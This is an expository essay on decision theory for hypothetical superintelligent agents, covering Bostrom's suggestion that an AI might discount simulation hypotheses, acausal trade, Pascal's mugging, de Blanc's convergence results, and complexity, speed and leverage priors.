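# Should a superintelligence discount simulation hypotheses and strange physics?

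## What it means to discount simulation hypotheses and strange physics

An agent that maximizes expected utility weighs each way the world might be by its probability and picks the act that does best on average. This rule doesn't exclude strange possibilities. The agent might be running on a computer built by someone in another world, or the laws of physics might allow far more than its experiments suggest. In either case, it might have more to gain or lose than in the world it seems to inhabit. Discounting these possibilities means giving them less weight in decisions than the rule would.

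Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) suggests in a parenthesis that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human) might work this way. Bostrom was looking for a fallback in case nobody manages to give an AI human values. He proposed building the AI so that AIs elsewhere could trade with it using few resources. Suppose the attempt to give it human values fails and produces a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, which wants as many paperclips as possible. The question is whether it would engage in acausal trade with AIs in other universes. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does in return.

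Bostrom writes that it "appears conceivable" that the paperclip maximizer would not find acausal trade profitable. It might value only paperclips it caused to exist itself. Or its makers might have built it to discount simulation hypotheses and far-fetched scenarios in which its "modal worldview is radically ...". It would then have no motive to trade for influence in possible worlds where physics allows many more paperclips.

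Bostrom warns that firm conclusions would need further details. He does not argue that a paperclip maximizer would have either feature, or recommend building either into an AI. If anything, the discount is a problem for him, since he wants an AI that trades.

The remark implies that a paperclip maximizer without the discount might have a reason to care about such worlds. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) advises people who suspect they live in a simulation to carry on as usual, brushing their teeth and being kind to others, but he finds it plausible that considerations about simulation "may affect what the superintelligence chooses to do".

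### Three ways of being wrong about the world

An AI that seems to be turning iron into paperclips on present-day Earth might be in a simulation, run by historians of a later civilization to reconstruct their own past. Bostrom (2003), the paper that set out the simulation argument, gave empirical reasons, based on known physics, for thinking that a technologically mature civilization could run vast numbers of simulations of human minds. An AI in the historians' simulation would be wrong about where it is but right about the laws of nature. The base world, which nobody is simulating, would have roughly the limits that the AI already believes in.

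Those limits force the historians to save computing power. Simulating a whole universe down to the last particle may well be infeasible, but Bostrom points out that simulators can fill in small or distant things only when somebody looks at them, and can step in when a simulated civilization begins to use too much computing power. The galaxies a paperclip maximizer hopes to turn into paperclips may therefore be little more than points of light in a program, in which case it gives up very little by leaving them alone.

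The computer could instead be in a world with different laws. The AI might measure a finite speed of light and a finite stock of usable energy, but these would be settings in a program running on a machine in a world where energy never runs out. Bostrom also allows that physics at the bottom level might permit vastly more powerful computers than the physics we observe, and that simulators might put their creatures in worlds very unlike their own. This AI would be wrong about both where it is and what is physically possible there.

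A third AI lives in an unsimulated world but is wrong about the laws of physics. It believes that the matter within its reach is all it will ever have, when a technology nobody has yet thought of would let it create new universes, each with its own supply of iron. (Bostrom mentions such "baby universes" in the FAQ, though in a different context.) The AI in Bostrom's parenthesis discounts both simulation hypotheses and mistaken physics. Discounting only the first would leave the baby universes at full weight, and discounting only the second would not affect the historians.

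"Modal" means "having to do with possibility", so a modal worldview covers which worlds are possible as well as the laws of one's own world. An AI could be completely right about its own universe and still be wrong to think that no universe has richer laws. It does not have to live in a richer universe to trade with somebody there.

This may recall the brain in a vat, a thought experiment about a person whose experiences all come from a supercomputer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes how the sceptic uses it to conclude that we don't even know that trees are green. The sceptic's argument requires only that the scenario be possible, but an agent that maximizes expected utility needs to know how probable it is and how much is at stake. Bostrom says that if we thought a few envatted brains existed somewhere in an infinite universe, we should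 perhaps give nonzero credence to being one of them, but we would have no reason for serious doubt so long as they were rare enough. In his simulation argument, he trusts ordinary science and works out what follows from it.

Nor need an AI in a simulation be deceived about very much. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who has always lived in a simulation has mostly true beliefs. On his view the hypothesis "I am in a simulation, and always have been" is a claim about what underlies physics: physical processes consist of computation, beings outside our space-time created them, and our minds interact with them from outside. Tables still exist if this is true. They are made of bits, much as quantum mechanics showed them to be made of something other than classical particles. (Somebody whom a scientist plugged in yesterday is worse off, because his words still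 refer to the world he came from.)

On Chalmers's view, a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation uses "hair" to mean virtual hair. An AI built inside a simulation would then presumably use "paperclip" to mean virtual paperclips, and the ones it makes would be genuine by its own standard. It is much less clear that bent wire in the base world would count. So whether a richer base world offers more of what the AI wants depends partly on what its goal refers to.

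### Probabilities, goals and trade without contact

An agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to it. Its prior is the set of credences it starts from, before it takes its evidence into account. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights; for a simple paperclip maximizer it is the number of paperclips. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

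EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, P(*w*) is the agent's credence that *w* is the actual one, and U(*a*, *w*) is the utility of doing *a* there. An act that yields 100 paperclips with probability 0.2, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 20.

Decision theorists disagree about how the act itself should bear on those probabilities, and the disagreement matters for acausal trade. In a simple example, two AIs are in universes that cannot exchange signals. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and neither cares which universe they are made in. Each has ten units of effort. In the paperclip AI's universe, a unit of effort makes one paperclip or three staples. In the staple AI's universe, it makes one staple or three paperclips. If each AI makes what it wants, there will be ten paperclips and ten staples in total, but if each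 makes what the other wants, there will be thirty of each.

But each AI can do even better by cheating. If the staple AI makes thirty paperclips while the paperclip AI keeps making its own ten, the paperclip AI gets forty. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in which two isolated players each gain by defecting but both lose when both defect. *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, notes that the players here cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They can rely only on their ability to predict each other very well.

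Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should judge an act only by what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of a good ...". Nothing the paperclip AI does affects the other universe, so if it follows this theory it cheats, because making ten paperclips at home gives it ten more paperclips whatever the staple AI does.

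In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by how good things would be *given that* it performs the act, whether or not the act is the cause, so P(*w*) in the formula becomes P(*w* | *a*). Suppose the two AIs reason so much alike that their choices match 90% of the time. Then cooperating has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 paperclips and cheating has 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13, so the paperclip AI cooperates by making staples.

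An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a policy, which is a complete plan of what to do for each thing it might observe. It picks the policy that looks best by its prior and keeps to that policy whatever it then learns. The Alignment Forum entry presents acausal trade as a special case of this theory, in which an agent treats its own algorithm as having causes as well as effects. Updateless decision theory also favours cooperation between two agents who can predict each other.

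### The price worth paying

The staple bargain is an instance of a comparison that applies to every scenario in this subject. Let C be what the agent gives up in the world it seems to inhabit, for the sake of some other scenario. Let p be its credence in that scenario, S the stake (how much of what it values could be gained or lost there), and k its influence, the share of the stake that its choice changes. Paying C is worthwhile when

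p × k × S > C

For the paperclip AI, C is the ten paperclips it does not make at home, and S is the thirty that the staple AI could make. Cooperating raises the probability of getting those thirty from 0.1 to 0.9, so k is 0.8. If the AI is certain that its trading partner exists, the left side is 24, which is more than ten, so it should cooperate. At a credence of one half, the left side is 12, and it should still cooperate. At one quarter, it is only 6, so the AI should make the ten paperclips itself instead.

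The example so far has assumed ordinary physics. If a unit of effort in the other universe instead makes three thousand paperclips rather than three, the stake rises to 30,000, and the credence at which the bargain breaks even falls from 5/12 to 1/2,400. A paperclip maximizer might then make staples just because it cannot rule out such a universe, and Bostrom's discount would prevent this.

The inequality assumes the agent gives up the full C in every case. That is right for the staple bargain, because the home universe is real whether or not the partner exists. But if an AI would be giving up galaxies that exist only if it is *not* in a simulation, it loses them only with probability 1 − p, so the right side should be (1 − p) × C. This correction is negligible when p is one in a thousand, but it halves the right side when p is one half.

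### Where a discount can sit

Bostrom does not say which part of the AI's design would produce the discount. It could apply to any of several quantities in the inequality, with different effects. A small value for one of these quantities is not necessarily a discount, since the AI may have examined the evidence for a scenario and found it poor. The natural baseline is an AI that wants paperclips wherever they are, holds all hypotheses to the same standard of evidence and ignores none.

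The most obvious way to apply a discount is to lower p by giving the AI a prior that makes worlds with rich physics extremely improbable. In the example with 30,000 paperclips at stake, an AI with a credence of 1/100 gets 240 on the left side of the inequality. Cutting that credence by a further factor of a hundred reduces the figure to 2.4, well below the ten it would give up. An updateless agent would need the cut in its prior, because later evidence for familiar physics does not reduce the weight it gives to other worlds.

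A prior over physical laws does not settle whether the AI is in a simulation, however. An AI with conventional views on physics may still conclude that it is probably simulated if it expects simulated agents with evidence like its own to outnumber unsimulated ones. To discount that scenario, it would have to leave the simulated agents out of the count or give each of them less weight.

Bostrom's own advice about priors weighs against a severe discount. Later in the 2014 paper, he favours a mixture of many different priors, including one that gives some probability to a universe no computer could compute. He reasons that a superintelligence will be good at gathering data, so having an efficient prior matters less than having one that never prevents it from learning an important truth. A severe enough discount in p would prevent it from learning such a truth.

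The AI's goals determine S. An AI that values only the paperclips it has itself caused to exist gains nothing from the staple AI's thirty, or even from thirty thousand, so its S is zero however firmly it believes in the other universe. This is the first of Bostrom's two reasons, but it doesn't apply to paperclips in a baby universe that the AI creates, because the AI caused those to exist. Arguably, it also doesn't apply to paperclips the AI makes with resources a simulator has given it.

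An AI's goals can also raise the stakes of unlikely scenarios. Bostrom considers an AI that values things less the later they come, by a fixed percentage a year. The discount is measured from a fixed date and extends into the past, so earlier things are worth more. At one per cent a year, a paperclip made a thousand years ago is worth about 21,000 made today, and one made ten thousand years ago is worth about 10^43. Such an AI would become "obsessed" with scenarios in which it exists far earlier than it seems to, for instance because it is in a simulation. These scenarios would determine what it does even if it gave them a tiny probability.

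A designer could instead leave credences and goals alone and add a rule to ignore any scenario whose probability falls below, say, one in a thousand. The AI would still believe that the rich universe has a probability of 1/2,000 and still want the paperclips in it, but it would choose as if that universe were impossible. Raising S would not change this AI's choices, whereas without the rule, a large enough S can always outweigh a low but nonzero p.

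That leaves k, which is where the decision theories disagree. An AI that counts only what it causes has no influence over the staple AI, so k is zero and it gives up nothing for it, even if it is sure that the other universe exists and it cares a great deal about what is in it. But this protects it only from partners it cannot causally affect. Bostrom finds it conceivable that simulators reward their creatures according to how they behave. If they do, the AI's act causes the simulator's observation, which causes the reward, so a causal decision theorist has to count that influence like any other.

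## Why worlds with richer physics can dominate the calculation

To weigh a strange world against the one it seems to inhabit, a paperclip maximizer has to know how many paperclips it could make in the ordinary one. Under known physics, that number is huge but finite. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization that already spans the stars could fairly easily send probes to the entire reachable universe. But nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so some galaxies will always be out of reach.

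Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach stars with a total mass of about 5 × 10^48 kg. At 99% of the speed of light, the figure is about 2 × 10^50 kg. If a paperclip weighs a gram and the AI can turn whole stars into steel, the faster probes give it about 2 × 10^53 paperclips. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates that 4 × 10^20 stars are reachable, or about three times as much matter. Including all the gas and dark matter would raise the total about a hundredfold. This section uses 10^53 paperclips as a round figure.

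In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applies this limit to all the matter within our cosmic horizon, and concludes that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, on about 10^90 bits, since the big bang. This figure covers only past computation, so it isn't a limit on how much an AI could compute in future.

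Lloyd points out that a quantum computer would need at least this many bits and operations to simulate the whole universe accurately. So if the AI is in a complete simulation of our universe, the base world must be able to support a computer with as much capacity as everything within our horizon.

### A factor of 10^30 from one disputed assumption

Even without simulators or new laws of nature, how much is at stake can depend on a single point of physics. A computer can in principle do much of its work without using up energy, but it has to erase bits to correct errors. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a minimum of about 3 × 10^-30 degrees.

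Sandberg and colleagues inferred that a civilization could do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy if it waited. The mass-energy of the Earth, used late enough, would power more computation than that of the whole observable universe would today. They suggested that we might see no aliens because the aliens are aestivating, or sleeping through the hot season.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that waiting for the background radiation to cool helps only if the computer has to dump its waste heat into that radiation. The computer uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state, and one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasing and push the disorder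 into the cold body until both reach the same temperature. This process doesn't use the background radiation, so there is no reason to wait for it to cool. A civilization gains by waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the negentropy in that matter.

This objection is convincing, since the universe is full of hot and cold bodies. But Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether the late gain in computation from waiting would survive a more realistic model of the cosmos. They also mention that the calculation could change if photons have a tiny mass. Experiments have ruled out masses above about 10^-18 electronvolts, but a mass of only 10^-35 electronvolts would matter at the temperatures needed for the full gain.

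An AI that wants as much computation as possible might be almost convinced by Bennett and colleagues, but still give a credence of one in a billion to the original claim that waiting multiplies its computation by 10^30. Its expected computation from waiting would then be at least 10^21 times what it would get by computing now, so it would wait. This holds even if a false claim would mean losing everything by waiting. An AI that wants solid paperclips has less reason to care about this dispute, because it will run out of matter to make them from, however little energy it needs to erase bits.

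### When the apparent world stops mattering

The same thing can happen with paperclips if the AI considers worlds where matter is less scarce. The numbers in the table below are invented and deliberately biased against the strange worlds. The AI is 99.99999999% sure of known physics, and its credence falls by a factor of ten billion with each row.

| Worldview | Credence | Paperclips at stake | Credence × stake |
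|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | almost 1 | 10^53 | 10^53 |
| Probes can travel faster than light | 10^-10 | 10^56 | 10^46 |
| Machines can copy matter | 10^-20 | 10^65 | 10^45 |
| The AI can create new universes | 10^-30 | 10^80 | 10^50 |
| Each new universe can create others | 10^-40 | 10^101 | 10^61 |
| Simulators with almost limitless energy will make paperclips for the AI | 10^-50 | 10^128 | 10^78 |

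Worlds with richer physics hardly affect the AI's decision at first. The AI could make 10^53 paperclips under ordinary physics, and it would give up at most 10^45 of them, a hundred-millionth, for the chance to copy matter. It would give up a thousandth for the chance to create new universes. But the possible payoff grows faster than its probability falls, and once new universes can create others, the payoff multiplied by its probability is 10^61 paperclips. The AI would then sacrifice all 10^53 paperclips for that chance, and would do so even if ordinary physics allowed ten million times as many.

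This calculation assumes that the AI's choice decides whether it gets the whole stake. If the AI has only a billionth of that influence, the universes that create others are worth 10^52 paperclips to it, and it would give up at most a tenth of the apparent world for them. The simulators would still be worth 10^69. If the AI has full influence but its credence in every strange world is cut by a further factor of 10^20, the simulators are worth 10^58, which is still more than the apparent world.

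The result depends on whether the stake grows faster than the credence shrinks. If each row multiplied the stake by exactly ten billion, every strange world would count as much as home, and a long enough list of them would still outweigh it if the same act were best in all of them. The AI could avoid this with a prior that falls faster than the stake rises. The leverage penalty is one such proposal, though Yudkowsky, in *Pascal's Muggle*, shares Bostrom's concern that even huge amounts of evidence can fail to overcome a severe enough prior.

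### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that a well-known way of setting priors leads to the same problem as the table, so the problem doesn't come only from choosing stakes that grow too fast. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a computer program that generates the agent's observations, and each extra bit in the program halves its prior probability. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The prior depends on the program's length but not on its running time or memory use, and a short program can describe an enormous world.

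Yudkowsky illustrates this with a notation for very large numbers, in which 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The number 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still, but takes only a few more bits to write down.

A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. For this to be true, our world would have to be a simulation, the base world would need room for a computation of that size, and the stranger would have to be in touch with whoever runs it. These conditions take many bits to specify, which makes the story extremely improbable. But even a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are characters in the Bible, then a 1, is nowhere near as small as 3^^^^3 is large. An agent that multiplies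 the probability by the number of lives at stake therefore pays the five dollars.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal reasonably refuses. He might give a promise of 100 livres a one in a thousand chance of being kept, but he gives a promise of 20,000 a much smaller chance because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims he can use magic to give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has this power and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and Pascal would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

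The mugger wins partly because he names the payoff after Pascal has named a probability. Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom, compares the exchange to a game in which one player names a probability of 1/*n* and the other then wins by naming any payoff *m* larger than *n*. Pascal should have asked what the promise was before saying how likely the mugger was to keep it. He could then have given a bigger promise a lower probability, as he did with the money.

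Yudkowsky's agent can't escape this way. It works out a separate probability for each promise, and bigger promises generally get lower ones, but the probabilities don't fall fast enough to offset the size of the promises. A person would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky says that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars" to the mugger, but admits that he can't formalize the reason. He worries that an AI built to calculate this way would lack that reluctance unless somebody added it, for instance as a rule to ignore very small probabilities.

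### When expected utility has no value at all

The table listed finitely many strange worlds, each with a definite expected payoff. If the list goes on forever, the sum may have no finite value. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves that if an agent has a computable utility function and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, its expected utilities are finite only if its utility function is bounded above and below.

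de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. He assumes that:

- The agent gives a nonzero prior probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.
- A computer can calculate, from the description of any such environment, a positive number that its probability does not fall below. A prior that halves with each extra bit of program meets this condition.
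- The agent's utility depends only on the sequence of its perceptions.
- Utility has no upper limit, and for any number, a computer can find a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

Every policy therefore has an infinite or undefined expected utility, whatever the agent has seen so far. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

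The proof relies on a sequence of numbers that grows too fast for any computable formula to stay above it. In a list of all computer programs, let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before it stops. Suppose a computable formula always gave a number larger than B(*n*). A program could then find its own place *m* in the list, apply the formula to *m* and print the answer, which would be larger than B(*m*). But B(*m*) is at least as large as anything program *m* prints, so no such formula exists. With a little more care, the same argument shows that B exceeds every computable formula infinitely often.

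For each program that prints one of these record numbers, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has observed and then gives the agent perceptions worth at least that number. The probabilities of these environments may shrink very quickly, but by assumption they stay above a lower bound that a computer can calculate. For infinitely many of the environments, the utility is large enough to outweigh that bound, so each contributes at least 1 to the expected utility and the sum can't converge to a finite value. Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because these environments match all the observations and so lose no probability when the agent learns from them.

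Expected values can fail to be finite even when an agent only compares two acts. De Blanc's construction uses environments in which the agent gets the same perceptions whatever it does, so they might be left out of the comparison. But the construction works equally well with environments that yield utility only if the agent's next act is to hand over its wallet. The difference between handing it over and keeping it then has no finite expected value. A real AI would have to stop adding up possible worlds somewhere, and what it did could depend on which strange world it considered last.

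The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an AI that wants paperclips to exist, rather than wanting to see them. De Blanc calls the restriction to perceptions perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that someone cares about their perceptions of family and friends but not about the people themselves. Without this assumption, whether the sum converges depends on the utility function, though he thinks the argument may extend to ones that aren't based on perceptions.

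He also considers changing the other assumptions. Some unbounded utility functions that no computer can calculate have finite expectations. A bounded utility function always has a finite expectation, and he thinks using one may be the simplest solution. The agent could also exclude some computable environments from its hypotheses. Bostrom's discount on far-fetched scenarios would do this if it gave enough of them a probability of zero.

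### Whether strange worlds cancel out

The most common reply is that strange worlds come in opposite pairs. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause enormous suffering in the world outside our simulation. But it might just as well prevent that suffering, so we have no reason to avoid typing it. Similarly, for every simulator who rewards the AI for making paperclips, there could be another who rewards it for not making them.

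For this to work, each world in which an act gains something must have a counterpart in which the act loses equally much, and the AI must find the two equally probable. Otherwise, the difference between the two credences is multiplied by the stake, so a larger stake requires a closer match. Suppose the AI is considering an act that would lose it all 10^53 paperclips at home. Where universes can create other universes, the stake in the table is 10^101, so the credences have to differ by less than 10^-48 for the AI to refuse. Since each is about 10^-40, they must agree to within one part in a hundred million. For the simulators with almost limitless energy, they must agree to within one part in 10^25.

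Solomonoff induction doesn't guarantee such a match. If the shortest program for one world is a single bit longer than the shortest program for its mirror image, the world gets roughly half the prior probability of its mirror image, so roughly half the stake doesn't cancel. Yudkowsky accepts that the opposing gods in Pascal's original wager might cancel out, because their rewards are supposedly all infinite and so arguably equal. But he argues that with finite stakes, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would completely dominate what the AI does. A designer could build the symmetry into the prior, but would have to decide which worlds count as mirror images.

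Evidence can also break the symmetry. Typing a row of letters gives us no clue about what simulators want, but the mugger has said what he will do, and another commenter replies that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others correctly object that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person and has an obvious motive for lying. These are good reasons to think his threat is very weak evidence, but it would be no evidence at all only if he were exactly as likely to kill people when paid as when not paid.

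Some acts are useful in many strange worlds. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and this plausibly holds under many different laws of physics. It would be surprising if worlds where simulators punish the AI for saving energy were exactly as probable as all the worlds where saved energy is useful.

If the AI thinks an act is equally likely to help or hurt, the expected gain from acting blindly is zero, and the cancellation works. But the AI could still try to find out which it is. Suppose one of two acts would gain it 10^101 paperclips and the other would lose it as many, and the AI has a credence of 10^-40 that it is in such a world. Learning which act is which would be worth 10^61 paperclips in expectation. Research with even one chance in ten million of succeeding would be worth 10^54, ten times everything the AI could make at home. So the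 AI would stop making paperclips and study simulators instead, unless it was almost certain that there was nothing to learn. This is close to what Wei Dai (2018) recommends in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, which is to get into a position to work out what to do, without paying any of Pascal's muggers yet.

The AI might also be unable to settle on exact credences. It might be able to say only that the difference between the probability of a gain and the probability of a loss is between −10^-42 and 10^-42. The expected gain is then anywhere from −10^59 to 10^59 paperclips. Adding the 10^53 paperclips from the apparent world is far too little to determine whether the total is positive or negative, so expected utility gives no answer. The AI could adopt a further rule to consider only the apparent world in such cases. It would then go back to making paperclips, but only because the rule discounts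 the strange worlds by giving them less weight than a range of credences requires.

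## Discounting through the prior

A designer could keep a paperclip maximizer working in the apparent world by giving it a prior in which worlds with many more paperclips at stake are too improbable to affect its choices. Suppose again that the AI's choice determines whether it gets all or none of the paperclips at stake. A world with a million times as many paperclips must then be more than a million times less probable than the apparent world, or the AI will sacrifice every paperclip in the apparent world for it. The prior could penalize worlds that are complicated, require a lot of computing, or give one agent enormous influence. More crudely, it could assign every strange world a credence of zero.

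### Penalizing complexity

Solomonoff induction uses a complexity prior, which gives a weight of about 2^-K to a hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. This is less severe than it sounds, since, as *Pascal's Muggle* points out, anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the result ends up believing in a sequence that had a probability of about one in a million beforehand.

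This prior can offset surprisingly large stakes. In the last row of the earlier table, simulators with almost limitless energy offered the AI 10^128 paperclips, compared with 10^53 in the apparent world. The AI will still favor the apparent world if the simulators' world is more than 10^75 times less probable, which takes about 250 extra bits of description. A computer uses about that many bits to store 31 letters of text, and a full description would have to cover the laws of the base world, the simulators' minds and their reasons for rewarding a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky allows a similar reply to a mugger who offers to save 10^100 lives, since a story that is short in English may need a long program. "Thor makes lightning" is a short explanation, but a program that simulated Thor's whole mind would be much longer than one that computed the equations of electromagnetism.

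The reply stops working when the stake grows faster than 2^K. A simulator who makes 10^(10^100) paperclips takes hardly more bits to describe than one who makes 10^128, since only the number changes. To offset the larger number, the description would have to be more than 10^100 bits long, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Yudkowsky concludes that the mugger needs to offer a number with at least two stacked exponents to defeat a complexity prior. He doesn't think the 10^18 happy days in Bostrom's version are enough, because he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers.

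Schmidhuber observes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that an extremely short program can run every computable universe in turn, while most individual universes have no short description. A richer world may even be simpler than a poorer one, because a program for a world with a fixed stock of matter has to specify the stock, and deleting that line might remove the limit. So a complexity prior discounts some strange worlds heavily and others hardly at all, and the discount depends little on how many resources a world contains.

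### Penalizing computation

Schmidhuber prefers what he calls a speed prior, which takes account of how much computation a program does as well as its length. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes universes with limited resources and is less likely to run a computation the more resources it needs. He therefore assumes that the things even the most efficient method cannot compute within time *t* have a total prior probability proportional to 1/*t*.

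He also gives a procedure for drawing a universe from this prior. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes *i* tosses, allow the program 2^*i* steps. Then run the program, tossing the coin again for each bit of input it reads and halving its allowance each time. This makes a universe that takes twice as long to compute half as likely.

Suppose that the number of paperclips in a world is proportional to the computing it takes. A world with 10^65 paperclips takes a trillion times as much computing as the apparent world, so it is a trillion times less probable. Since 10^-12 × 10^65 = 10^53, it is worth exactly as much to the AI as the apparent world. The same is true of a world with 10^101 or 10^128 paperclips, because the probability falls as fast as the number of paperclips grows, so no single world can outweigh the apparent one.

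Several of them together still can. Consider a short program that goes on creating universes until the Great Programmer stops it. It might reach twice the size of the apparent world, or four times, or eight times, and each size is half as probable as the one before. Every size is then worth 10^53 paperclips in expectation. An act that pays off at each of the first hundred sizes is worth a hundred times as much as staying at home, and the full sum is infinite. (Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time of his own procedure is infinite for the same reason.)

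A steeper penalty would fix this. If a world N times as rich as home were N² times less probable, the world with 10^65 paperclips would be worth only 10^41 paperclips. Worlds of all the sizes in the example would together be worth as much as home, and those at least a billion times as rich would together be worth about two billionths as much.

A penalty on running time penalizes hypotheses with more paperclips only if each paperclip takes some computing. A program could represent an enormous number of paperclips in a few steps by storing a single number. If the AI's goal counts these virtual paperclips as real, the number at stake can outweigh any penalty on running time.

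The penalty also applies to the ordinary universe. The AI's fastest probes could reach about 2 × 10^50 kg of stars, while the Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kg. If computing time is proportional to mass, a world with real stars takes over 10^25 times as long to compute as one that consists of the Earth and some points of light. The shortcut has to be part of the program, but unless it adds about 85 bits, the AI will conclude that the stars aren't there. A speed prior chosen to make the AI ignore simulations might therefore convince it that it is in a simulation that leaves out the stars.

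Schmidhuber accepts some odd predictions. On his prior, the chance that the universe will last 2^*n* times as long as it has so far is at most 2^-*n*, unless its early states were much harder to compute than its later ones. An AI that planned to wait 1.4 trillion years for space to cool would have to give the universe at most about one chance in a hundred of lasting that long. He also predicts that events physicists regard as random, such as the moment when a neutron decays, follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program produces. He says that nobody has looked for such a pattern systematically. Finding one would be remarkable evidence for a speed prior, but at present the prior conflicts with mainstream physics and no observation supports it.

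An AI with this prior could still learn a great deal. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed that Schmidhuber's prior successfully predicts deterministic sequences that a computer can produce in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. They also proposed a variant that can predict sequences involving chance if a computer can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time. These results are reassuring only if the real world can be computed quickly, and a world with richer physics might well take much longer. Neither prior can itself be computed in polynomial time, so a real AI would have to approximate it.

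### Penalizing influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed penalizing a hypothesis according to how many people it would put in the agent's power. Suppose a world contains N people and one of them can decide what happens to all the others. Somebody who doesn't know which of these people they are has a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. The prior probability of being in that position is therefore at most 1/N, however probable the world is. With N lives at stake, the expected gain is at most one life, and the mugger can't raise it above that by naming a larger N.

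*Pascal’s Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and loosens it slightly. As many as ten people might share responsibility for an event, and as many as ten decisions might together settle one person's fate, so Yudkowsky sets the limit at 100/N. He then checks whether it would prevent us from believing in our own apparent importance. If the galaxies we can reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, the prior probability that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would be responsible for all of it is about 10^-68. It takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome that, and our eyes send us about a million bits a second. If nobody elsewhere has experiences like ours, we can quickly become convinced that we are on Earth. (The penalty doesn't settle whether we are in a simulation, which would dilute our influence.)

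Hanson's argument counts people, though, and a paperclip maximizer cares about paperclips. If a world contains one AI and 10^101 paperclips, there is nobody else the AI might have been, so the argument gives no penalty. Yudkowsky says the argument also works for "causal nodes", roughly anything with causes and effects, which includes paperclips. But the AI would then have to treat being an AI rather than a paperclip as powerful evidence against worlds with many paperclips, and it is hard to see why it should.

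Even for people, the penalty can be too strong. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, or 10^(10^100), for five dollars. When the agent refuses, the mugger tears open the sky and appears behind it, sitting at a keyboard. The agent can now believe that the mugger runs a simulation, but it still cannot believe that paying him will save that many lives. The prior probability of that is about one in a googolplex, and overcoming it would take roughly 10^100 bits of evidence. Whatever the mugger shows the agent, his claim remains less probable than a hallucination caused by the agent's neurons rearranging themselves by chance.

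A few days later, the agent's colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people if we don't destroy ourselves first. The agent has to reject the equations because they would make present-day humans too influential. I think this case is more damaging, because the colleague has ordinary scientific evidence and wants nothing from the agent.

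An agent that applies the penalty may still pay the mugger, even though it doesn't believe him. Suppose the open sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The agent's credence rises from one in N to a billion in N, and with N lives at stake, the expected gain is a billion lives. It hands over the five dollars, and would do the same if the mugger had named a much larger N. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than a flat refusal, but he is uneasy about an agent that pays while almost certain that it is doing no good. The penalty is also weaker than it looked for a designer who wants the AI to ignore strange worlds. The AI still weights such worlds in proportion to the evidence for them, and evidence that favors one by a billion to one amounts to only 30 bits.

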